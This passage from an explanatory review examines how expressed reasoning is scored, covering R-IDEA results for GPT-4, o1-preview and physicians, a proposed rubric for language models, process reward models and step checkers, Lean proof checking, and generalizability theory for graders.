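ART would probably expose the weakness in the full note's plan, since a teacher rating the choice of tests could ask why the man needs no electrocardiogram. The evidence for its scores is more limited. In one study, 152 teachers each watched two videos of scripted presentations and rated them on a longer version of the tool. Scores in each domain rose with the overall rating, but the same teacher gave both after watching the same video, so a favourable general impression could have raised them together.

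### Evidence for R-IDEA scores

Schaye and colleagues organised their evidence using Messick's framework. For content, four physicians with experience in teaching clinical reasoning refined the descriptions over three rounds, using 90 notes. For response process, they had colleagues outside the group try the tool, and these colleagues could use it after a 15-minute introduction. This shows that the tool is easy to learn, but not that the newcomers gave the same marks as the developers.

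The main sample was 252 notes by 13 residents and 17 fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) at one New York medical centre. Breathlessness and chest pain were the most common complaints, so the sample suits the running case. Three of the developers each rated the same 50 notes. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the notes rather than the raters, was 0.84 out of 1. It had been 0.55 in an early round with the original IDEA tool, though on only 15 notes.

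The improvement is encouraging, but these raters had spent three rounds resolving disagreements about what the descriptions meant. The paper also does not state whether 0.84 applies to one rater's marks or to the average of three raters' marks. If it applies to the average, the figure for a single rater would be about 0.64, which matters because a single rater marked four-fifths of the notes.

Cronbach's alpha was 0.53 for all four parts and 0.69 without the summary. A trainee who summarises well may therefore not be much better at justifying a diagnosis, and a total score can hide the difference. Schaye and colleagues suggest the summary may also be harder to rate without knowing the patient.

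Schaye and colleagues had too few trainees to study relations to other variables. The original IDEA has a little evidence of this kind, a correlation of 0.24 between students' scores and their final grades in internal medicine. For evidence of consequences, Schaye and colleagues reported only the pass mark and that 53% of notes reached it. They did not report whether feedback based on the scores improved trainees' notes.

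The largest gap is that the study did not establish whether a good note reflects good reasoning. A doctor may think carefully and write little, as the brief note's writer might have done, or reach a diagnosis on instinct and write the reasons afterwards. The study also did not examine whether patients with high-scoring notes had fewer missed diagnoses or better care. Testing that would require following patients after admission and accounting for how ill they were and how hard their cases were to diagnose.

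A later project led by Schaye used 1,150 residents' notes from New York and Cincinnati to develop software for assessing documented reasoning. Even software that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would give the full note top marks if the raters had not checked its facts.

### GPT-4 scores high and makes more mistakes

Stephanie Cabral and colleagues applied R-IDEA to language models in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). They used 20 simulated cases, each with four stages: the first presentation, further questions about symptoms, the physical examination and test results. According to Healio (2024), 21 attending physicians and 18 residents each received one randomly chosen case, while GPT-4 completed all 20 with the same instructions.

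GPT-4 had the highest median score but also the highest rate of incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports incorrect reasoning in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses, 12.5% of the attending physicians' and 2.8% of the residents'. The table adds the counts of perfect scores for the same cases and o1-preview's result, both published later in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026).

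| Who wrote the responses | Median R-IDEA score | Perfect scores | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 10 | 78 of 80 (98%) | Not given |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 11 |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 10 |
| Residents | 8 | 16 of 72 (22%) | 2 |

Among the three groups with error counts, those with higher scores made more errors. Rheumatology Republic's *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning* reports the counts, which are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Longer responses may also contain more errors because they contain more statements. That is a reason to score completeness and correctness separately, since a reader who acts on a longer answer is exposed to all of its mistakes.

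The scores show that GPT-4 wrote more complete accounts than the doctors, with similar diagnostic accuracy. They do not fully support the senior researcher Adam Rodman's statement that the study showed AI demonstrates real reasoning, perhaps better than people's, which he made in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), an announcement from BIDMC, the researchers' hospital. A small pilot, *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, also used R-IDEA and found that a specially trained GPT-4 outscored junior residents.

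### What 78 perfect scores mean

Brodeur and colleagues had two attending physicians mark o1-preview's 80 responses and a third settle disagreements. They took the scores for GPT-4 and the doctors from the 2024 study. As in their Grey Matters comparison, o1-preview and the doctors therefore had different markers, who may not have been equally strict.

The two markers agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. Since 78 responses had perfect final scores and the markers disagreed on only one, at most three responses can have received less than ten from either marker. The kappa depends on those few responses, so it provides little evidence of whether the two would agree on mediocre notes.

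A test on which 98% of responses get the maximum score also cannot show whether a newer model reasons better than o1-preview, or whether some of the 78 perfect responses were much better than others. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London says that models have saturated these benchmarks. He adds that a wrong answer is more dangerous the more fluently a model writes it, and R-IDEA cannot detect that danger.

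Counting only perfect scores also makes small differences look large. MDedge reports an estimated 99% chance that GPT-4 scores at least eight, so its 33 imperfect responses probably fell one or two points short. The gap between 47 and 78 perfect scores could come from a few more pieces of data supporting the alternatives.

The doctors' scores were more spread out. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) gives ranges of 6 to 10 for attending physicians and 4 to 9 for residents. These can't be the full ranges, because 16 of the residents' responses scored 10. They probably cover the middle half of the scores. Some doctors wrote much less complete accounts than the model did.

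Part of the reason may be that thoroughness takes a model almost no effort. o1-preview's instructions were to give a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, which are what R-IDEA marks. The doctors in the 2024 study had similar instructions, so the request was not unfair. But doctors learn to write for busy colleagues who can fill in obvious steps, and because the case was simulated, no patient would benefit from another sentence about why a heart attack was less likely. The trainees in New York lost more points on this part than on any other when they wrote about real patients. The published results of the 2024 study give only total scores, so it is unclear whether its doctors did too.

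Brodeur and colleagues also used a measure that depends more on content. For 18 of the same cases, they calculated the share of diagnoses a doctor must not miss that appeared after the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. With so few cases, a real advantage could have gone undetected, but there was no gap nearly as large as the one in perfect scores.

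Near-perfect R-IDEA scores are still good evidence that o1-preview reliably wrote organised, explicit accounts. This is useful because colleagues can check stated reasons more easily than unstated ones. To test whether the model also reasons better, researchers could show the doctors the scoring descriptions in advance, mix their notes with the model's, hide who wrote each note, and score whether each reason is accurate as well as whether it is present.

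### A proposed rubric for language models

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026, revised October 2026) describes a rubric that would mark accuracy directly. The rater judges seven domains, most of them divided into smaller parts, and marks each part from 1 to 5. The table applies the domains to the full note, with illustrative ratings based on the published descriptions.

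| Domain | What the rater judges | The full note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the facts are right and the case supports them | 1, because its false statements could lead to harm |
| Reasoning process | Whether the steps are supported, connected, relevant and complete | 1 for support, higher for connection |
| Diagnostic reasoning | The summary, differential, choice of tests and causal claims | High for the summary, 1 for tests |
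| Temporal reasoning | Dates, trends and the order of events | Not applicable to this single assessment |
| Uncertainty | Confidence, response to new evidence and requests for missing information | 1 for confidence |
| Safety | Urgency, avoidance of harm and resistance to misleading suggestions | Low, with a safety flag |
| Communication | Clarity, suitability for the reader and following instructions | High |

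A note with a perfect R-IDEA score would therefore do badly in most domains that matter for this patient. The brief note would do better on accuracy and safety but lose some marks for what it leaves unexplained.

Several rules in the rubric protect sound but unexpected reasoning. A step must be clinically defensible on the evidence, but it need not follow from it with strict logic. Responses earn credit for covering the required points or "clinically defensible equivalents", even if they take a different route from the reference answer. The rubric also penalizes repetition and irrelevance, which should reduce the reward for padding, but it does not penalize length that helps to explain a decision.

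Raters may use only the evidence available when the model had to answer. If a model assesses the man before anyone has looked at his legs, its summary should not lose marks for omitting the swelling, and its differential should not lose marks just because it did not rank embolism, the eventual diagnosis, first. If the model could have asked about his legs and the case authors had listed this as essential, failing to ask would limit its mark for seeking information to 2, but would not automatically lower its mark for the summary.

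The safety flag handles errors that good work elsewhere should not offset. In the proposed weighting for diagnostic tasks, safety makes up 10% of the total. A response with 5 in every other domain and 1 for safety would average 4.6:

0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 4.6

The rater therefore reports the flag separately, regardless of the average score. Case authors must define what triggers it before they see any responses. For this man, they might list ruling out a heart attack without an electrocardiogram, or sending him home before testing for an embolism. A response without a flag contains none of the listed errors, but it may still be unsafe.

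Jiang and colleagues state that no one has yet tested the rubric's reliability or validity. They combined ideas from existing instruments and benchmarks without a formal consensus process, and their weights are suggestions. They recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 cases with expert ratings. They warn that raters will need training, since even trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement with a later version of ART.

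Raters may find it hard to agree on some of the finer distinctions. On the clarity scale, a 4 requires a "well-organised" response and a 5 an "optimally structured" one, and reasonable raters could disagree about which score a response deserves. One mistake can also lower several marks. The false rule about embolism, for example, is a factual error, an unsupported step and a source of false certainty. Jiang and colleagues ask raters to record the error once and link it to each mark it affects. This makes the overlap visible, but the error still counts more than once in the average.

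### Why the domains still need a key

General descriptions cannot specify what matters for a particular patient. The rubric gives its lowest mark to a differential that misses "a case-critical diagnosis or dangerous mimic". Suppose a response for the man with the swollen leg covers embolism, heart attack and collapsed lung, but not aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that can also cause chest pain. A rater who considers dissection critical would give it 1, while another rater following the same rubric might give it 4.

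Jiang and colleagues therefore require a case-specific key as well. Before marking begins, the people who prepare the key must decide which diagnoses and actions are essential, which alternatives are acceptable, what evidence the model had and which errors are critical to safety. For this man, they would have to decide whether a D-dimer test, a CT scan and an ultrasound of the leg are all reasonable first tests, and whether that depends on how likely the writer judged embolism to be.

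This brings back the work of a key-features examination and the risk of leaving out a sound option. Allowing defensible equivalents helps only if the rater recognises one that the key does not list, so the rater also needs clinical knowledge.

The same limit applies to automated marking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that judge models could eventually mark the first three domains, and cite the strong correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores in MedThink-Bench. But that judge was given the experts' steps for every question, and did much worse without them. A pilot of the new rubric could measure how much the marks depend on the key by having one group of clinicians mark the responses with the key and another with only the general descriptions.

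## Checking each step without a reference

A general rubric still needs a key for each patient. Step-by-step checking tries to do without one. The marker asks whether each step is true and whether it follows from the case and the earlier steps, so any sound line of reasoning can pass. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where solutions with the right answer often contain bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first mistake in solutions by open language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% for primary-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest Olympiad-level set.

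### Splitting a trace and combining the scores

Usually, a program splits the reasoning trace into steps, a person or a model tests each step, and a formula combines the results.

The simplest way to split a rationale into steps is to break the text at every sentence or blank line, but Lee and Hockenmaier point out that models lay out their text differently, so one "step" may be a phrase and another a whole argument. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redo the paragraph breaks in every solution to make the steps comparable. The model also changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

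Whether a trace passes can depend on the formula used to combine its step scores. The table splits the only-cause rationale and the clot rationale into five steps each. The scores are invented, and each represents a checker's estimate of the probability that the step is correct.

| Step | Only-cause rationale | Score | Clot rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He has chest pain and breathlessness | 0.95 | He has chest pain and breathlessness | 0.95 |
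| 2 | One leg is swollen | 0.95 | One leg is swollen | 0.95 |
| 3 | Only embolism causes both symptoms together | 0.30 | A clot in a deep vein could explain the swelling | 0.80 |
| 4 | So he certainly has an embolism | 0.95 | A piece of it could have travelled to his lungs | 0.80 |
| 5 | We should order the test to confirm it | 0.95 | Embolism is likely enough to order the test | 0.75 |
| **Mean** | | 0.82 | | 0.85 |
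| **Minimum** | | 0.30 | | 0.75 |
| **Product** | | 0.24 | | 0.43 |

Step 4 of the only-cause rationale scores well because it follows from step 3. With a pass mark of 0.5, both rationales pass on the mean of their step scores, only the clot rationale passes on the minimum, and neither passes on the product.

If step scores are averaged, four good steps can hide a false one, and a writer can raise the mean further by adding obvious truths. The minimum scores an argument by its weakest step, which suits the only-cause rationale. But it doesn't reflect how many steps are weak, and one mistake by the checker can give a good trace a low score. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if errors are independent. It falls as arguments get longer, so twenty steps at 0.95 each give only 0.36.

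The way step scores are combined matters less when they only have to rank solutions to the same problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, used step scores to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, and ranking by the lowest step score did so for 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

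### The early metrics

The first automatic step checks compared texts. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offered a suite of scores, of which two show the method. One measures how closely a step resembles something in the question, using embeddings. The other uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts another:

support for a step = (1 + its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the question) / 2

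consistency of the trace = 1 − the highest probability that any step contradicts any sentence in the question

The only-cause rule would probably do well on both, because it repeats the patient's symptoms and nothing in his notes contradicts it. ROSCOE also has a score for missing steps, but it needs a reference to identify them.

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, treated a trace as an informal proof. Their program divides each step into premises and a conclusion, then estimates whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the conclusion contradicts anything earlier. A third score, information gain, measures how much easier a step makes it to predict the trace's own answer:

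gain = log P(answer, given the steps up to and including this one) − log P(answer, given only the earlier steps)

A false step can have a large gain. For example, if the only-cause rule raised the predicted probability of "embolism" from 0.5 to 0.9, its gain would be log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The overall score for each property is the lowest score any step receives for that property.

ReCEval was good at finding errors that researchers had planted. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the presence of invented information, compared with 0.62 for ROSCOE. On traces that models had written, its correlation with human ratings of overall quality was only 0.36 for primary-school mathematics and 0.22 for questions about a passage of text.

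*SocREval* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) replaced the formulas with instructions to GPT-4. The model first wrote its own answer to the question, then criticised the response, then gave it a mark from 1 to 5. Across four datasets, the marks had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.40 when GPT-4 was simply asked for a mark. Because GPT-4 uses its own answer as a reference, the method is only partly reference-free. GPT-4 might use the only-cause rule in its own answer and then approve the same rule in the response.

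Two kinds of checker have largely replaced these metrics. One is a general reasoning model instructed to find mistakes, an approach descended from SocREval. The other is the process reward model, which scores each step.

### Process reward models and human labels

Lightman and colleagues trained the best-known early process reward model on human labels. The labellers read each solution in order and marked every step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress. The labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step.

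The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current model rated highly even though the answer was wrong, which meant the model had missed at least one mistake in each.

The model learned from this data to estimate the probability that each step is correct. In a test on 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a correct solution from 100 candidates per question 72.9% of the time. A model trained only on whether final answers were right did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer gave the correct one 61.3% of the time.

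It could still miss plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model accepted a solution that counted only five of the 30 possible outcomes as returning the same colour, giving 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she moved and can return either, so there are ten such outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

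### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to generate them. Their program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times, eight in their main experiments. It then checks how many of these continuations reach the known answer:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

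hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first error. If any continuation from the middle of the solution succeeds, the program searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

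Wang, Li and colleagues define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. Of the four criteria for judging a step, this is utility, not validity, and a step can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model goes on to solve it only 5% of the time. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. Now suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers 20% of the time. At least one of the eight continuations then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the step gets a hard label of 1.

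The rule "only embolism causes both symptoms" would probably get a perfect label, because nearly every continuation from it would end with an order to test for embolism, which is the right decision for this patient.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels for training the same kind of model. They tested each version on ProcessBench, whose F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. They also had each version pick the best of eight solutions.

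| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. But a developer who looked only at that column would see no reason to pay for human labels, even though they produced the model that was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, a sign that they were partly grading the answer.

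To fix this, they kept a solution only if the continuations and a judge model placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked roughly as well as training on all the judge's labels. Checked labels are still valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

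### How well current checkers find errors

In the most recent comparison, *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of step labels and compared it with large commercial models that only received instructions. One set was PRM800K. The other, also called LeanPRM, takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

| Checker | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
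|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 42.5 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

The PRMBench figures show how often the checker found the first error. The last two columns show balanced accuracy on whole responses to very hard problems, mostly proofs. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad responses, so guessing scores about 50. The untrained model scores below that on Hard2Verify partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

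The commercial models were right about these difficult responses roughly 85% of the time, which is good enough to help a human marker but not to replace one. Training on PRM800K brought the small model close to the commercial models on ProcessBench, where the short solutions resemble the training data, but not on the proofs. Success at one kind of step-checking is therefore weak evidence of success at another, even within mathematics.

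No checker located the first error in even half of the PRMBench cases. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that a language model planted those errors and people verified them, and that they include faults of simplicity as well as soundness. A checker might reasonably accept a step that is true but redundant, so some misses may not be failures of logic.

Scores on ProcessBench have also stopped rising. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, above everything in the table, although the prompts differed. The labels may account for part of the remaining gap. Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level expertise, who hesitated over hard problems until they received reference solutions. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions in the hardest set. Up to five annotators labeled each solution,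 and the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three annotators agreed. The finished benchmark leaves out many of the cases that divided the experts, as script concordance tests do.

Disagreement is greater where there are no calculations to check. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies step scores to systems that search documents before answering. One model labelled the steps, and a stronger model audited a sample. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on reasoning steps, where they had to decide whether a thought added useful information. The last figure is barely above chance, though it is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

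### Three proposals from 2026

Several researchers have tried to score a whole trace instead of adding up scores for isolated steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges traces in pairs. A language model first turns each trace into a graph that shows which steps build on which and where the argument branches and rejoins. A judge model then compares the two traces on whether the overall structure is efficient and stays on target, and whether the individual steps are concise and correct. It judges the structure from summaries of every part of the trace, and the steps from only the main path to the answer. Because judges can favour whichever trace comes first, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and kept only consistent preferences.

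A smaller model, trained on 103,000 such preferences, gives each trace a single score. All the training traces had correct answers, so the model had to learn something other than which answers were right. Using the score to choose among traces improved results by up to 19.3%, and using it in training improved them by up to 3.9%. These gains show that the score helps models succeed at tasks, which is again closer to utility than to soundness. The focus on the main path could also be a weakness in diagnosis. If a doctor considers a heart attack in a side branch of the reasoning and dismisses it for a bad reason, the judge of individual steps may never read that reason.

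The Filtered Reasoning Score looks only at the traces in which a model is most confident, since those are the ones a user is likely to see. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, calculate it as follows:

1. The model answers each problem 16 times.
2. The confidence of each trace is the average probability of its least likely words, roughly the lowest tenth.
3. The program keeps the most confident 10% of all the traces on a benchmark and samples 50 of them.
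4. GPT-4o-mini marks each one from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, coherence, utility and factuality.
5. The program rescales each mark to (mark − 1)/4 and averages them.

Ranking nine models across six benchmarks by this score instead of by accuracy moved the most accurate model down to seventh place and the eighth most accurate up to second. Two models that both solved 63.6% of one set of mathematics problems had scores 16.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. A third model, Phi-4-Reasoning, had the most accurate confident traces, at 79.3%, but they scored only 69.7 because many contained degenerate text around a correct solution.

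The judge also receives the correct answer, so this method does use a reference, though not a reference rationale. Its marks came within one point of human marks 78% of the time, but two people choosing marks from 1 to 5 at random would do so 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 with human marks is better evidence of agreement. Averaging is still a problem because the first three marks are strongly correlated (at least 0.90), while factuality is largely separate. The only-cause rationale could fail on factuality alone and still score 0.75, as with a simple average of the four criteria.

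MarODE, from Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, returns to formulas. Its score is a weighted sum of three parts:

- Coherence: the program takes random walks among the steps, with probabilities that depend on their embeddings, and counts how often a move lands on a neighbouring step. This is the "Markovian" part, because each move depends only on the current position.
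- Quality: the program deducts for repetition and uses a differential equation to track whether the argument keeps moving in one direction.
- Evidence: a classifier estimates whether the evidence supports or contradicts each step.

Nandi and colleagues damaged traces to different degrees and checked whether the scores fell as the damage increased. They measured this with Somers' D, which is 1 when a score always ranks the less damaged trace higher and 0 when it does no better than chance. MarODE reached 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the average of ROSCOE's scores and less than 0.05 for ReCEval. This is a large relative improvement, but even a value of 0.29 means that MarODE ranks about 65% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. Its agreement with human judgements on four other datasets ranged from 0.17 to 0.34.

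Removing MarODE's evidence part often improved its results on damaged traces, in one case from 0.29 to 0.33. This suggests that MarODE mainly measures order and flow, which a smooth but false argument also has. The judge model in the comparison did even worse than ROSCOE, but it was a weak baseline, since prompted models do far better on other step-checking tests.

### Formal proof as the limiting case

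Checking the steps of a formal proof requires no judgement. The writer states the theorem and every step in a precise language, and the proof checker Lean tests each step against fixed logical rules. Lean doesn't compare the proof with a reference solution, so it accepts any valid proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A second version had 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes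 computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein that confirmed both. Both versions pass Lean's check, but one is more than 200 times as long as the other, so any score that rewarded brevity or resemblance to a reference proof would rate them very differently.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one. To build their training data, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean. They labeled the sentence matching the first failed line, and every sentence after it, as incorrect. Another Claude model audited 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 that Lean had passed, but found no mistake in 20 of the 47 that had failed. The mathematics was often sound, and only the translation into Lean was faulty.

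The researchers removed the types of failure that came mainly from translation. The auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound among the two most common types of supposed mathematical error. A sound informal argument can therefore fail a formal check because its writer left out something obvious or worded it badly.

Clinical reasoning lacks two things that Lean depends on. The first is a set of agreed premises. In mathematics, everyone can start from the same axioms and definitions. For the man with the swollen leg, the premises include how common embolism is among similar patients and how much more common a swollen leg is in patients with an embolism than in those without. Doctors estimate these figures from different studies and experience.

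The second assumption is that the steps are deductive. New information can't invalidate a valid proof, but doctors have to act on diagnoses that a later test may overturn, such as an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung.

Lean could still check parts of a clinical argument. Given a 15% starting probability of embolism and a finding four times as common with embolism as without it, Lean could confirm that the new probability is 60/145, or about 41%. It could not confirm that either input is correct, or that 41% is high enough to justify a scan. It would also accept the only-cause rationale if the writer entered the false rule as a premise, because the conclusion follows from it.

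### Five good steps and no electrocardiogram

A more careful checker could catch a false rule. An omission is harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to find. Consider this trace for the same patient:

1. He has chest pain and breathlessness, and one leg is swollen.
2. A clot in a deep vein could explain the swelling.
3. A piece of that clot could have travelled to his lungs and caused the other symptoms.
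4. The swelling therefore makes pulmonary embolism more likely.
5. A CT scan of the lung arteries would show whether he has one, so we should order it now.

Every step is true or well supported, and each leads to the next. If a checker gave each step 0.95, the trace would pass whether its overall score was the mean, the minimum or the product of the step scores. But the writer never considers a heart attack, which still had a probability of about 17% in the earlier invented figures, and never orders an electrocardiogram. If the scan shows no clot, a doctor who follows this reasoning might send the man home.

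Multiplying the step scores can even give a higher score to the trace that leaves something out. Suppose another doctor writes the same five steps and adds three good ones about checking for a heart attack. If every step scores 0.95, the longer trace scores 0.66 and the shorter one 0.77.

Mathematical proofs can leave out cases too, and "missing cases" is one of the error types in the LeanPRM data. But a theorem specifies what its proof has to cover. If the theorem is about all whole numbers and the proof deals only with even ones, the final step does not follow, and Lean rejects it. By contrast, "order a scan" can be the right conclusion even if nobody has considered the heart, so that omission doesn't make any step invalid.

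An evaluator could expose the gap by requiring every rationale to end with a claim that a checker can reject, such as "no other dangerous condition needs a test now". But to reject it, the checker would need to know which dangerous conditions fit this patient, and a list of those conditions is an answer key.

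## How many cases and graders a score needs

Keys, rubrics and most step-by-step checks need a person or a model to award the marks. In medical examinations, the choice of cases usually affects the reliability of scores more than the choice of grader does. Judge models can also be biased towards particular models' answers.

### Why one case is a poor guide to the next

In the 1970s, researchers who watched doctors and students work through cases found that diagnostic performance on one case did not predict performance on another, as *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* recounts. Medical educators call this case specificity, and *Clinical Reasoning* describes it as the field's most reproducible result. People perform inconsistently even on problems with the same diagnosis.

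In *Sources of Measurement Error in an ECG Examination*, Solomon and Ferenchick measured the effect among medical students who interpreted electrocardiograms and proposed first steps in treatment. In one of their studies, 92 students each saw two examples of each of four heart problems, plus two normal tracings. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.07 between scores on tracings of different problems, and only 0.08 between scores on two tracings of the same problem. Both estimates are imprecise. Unusual tracings probably don't explain the low correlations, because the teachers had looked for classic examples.

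Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, raise the possibility that some of this inconsistency comes from imprecise measurement. Students can also be inconsistent within a single case. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed three Canadian key-features examinations taken by 6,342 students and traced about 80% of the error to differences between questions about the same patient. For a fixed testing time, the estimated reliability was lowest with one question per case (0.541) and highest with two or three (0.579). A test therefore needs many cases, but it can be useful to include more than one question about each.

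### Splitting up the error

Generalizability theory estimates how much each source of error contributes to a score. Suppose every student answers every case and every grader marks every answer. Four quantities then affect how reliably the scores rank the students:

- S: how much students differ in overall ability.
- SC: how much each student's performance varies from case to case, which is case specificity.
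- SG: how much individual graders favour particular students.
- E: everything else, including disagreements about single answers.

Each is a variance. For a test with c cases and g graders, the reliability of the ranking is:

coefficient = S / (S + SC/c + SG/g + E/(c × g))

Solomon and Ferenchick's first study, in which seven teachers marked ten students on six tracings, provides estimates for an example calculation. The estimates were 0.78 for S, 2.40 for SC, 0 for SG and 1.28 for E.

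ten cases, one grader: 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.240 + 0 + 0.128) = 0.68

one case, ten graders: 0.78 / (0.78 + 2.400 + 0 + 0.128) = 0.24

Having ten graders mark one case takes ten marks per student, as does having one grader mark ten cases. Ten graders can establish precisely how well a student handled one case, but their marks don't show how the student would handle the others. Using two graders instead of one on the ten-case test would raise the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.72, while keeping one grader and adding ten more cases would raise it to 0.81.

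The estimates are rough because there were so few students. In a second study, S was 0.46, SC 2.71, SG 0.07 and E 1.12. A test with one grader needs 19 cases to reach 0.80 by the first set of figures and 86 by the second. Most of the difference comes from the small SG term, because adding cases does not reduce a grader's preference for particular students.

The formula leaves out case difficulty and grader strictness because they affect every student equally. But they matter when examiners compare scores with a fixed pass mark. On the first study's figures, including them lowers the coefficient for ten cases and one grader to 0.46. Giving each case to a different grader would raise it to 0.61 with no extra marking.

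*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the theory to judge models, with AI systems in place of students. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5. With a single judge, the coefficient cannot exceed S/(S + SG), however many questions the test has. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, that ceiling was 0.60 when estimated from all nine judges and 0.798 when estimated from only the six current ones. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions would take 25 judges similar to the full nine, or five similar to the current six.

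On the same material, switching the judges' instructions from a generic rubric to MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

### When agreement is high and kappa is low

Two graders can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians rate the test plans o1-preview proposed for published cases as unhelpful, helpful or exactly right. The physicians' raw agreement was 87% (113 of 130 plans), but their kappa was only 0.26.

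The reason is that nearly all the ratings fell in one class. In the final scores, 87.5% of plans were exactly right and 1.5% were unhelpful. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82% of plans:

(0.869 − 0.823) / (1 − 0.823) = 0.26

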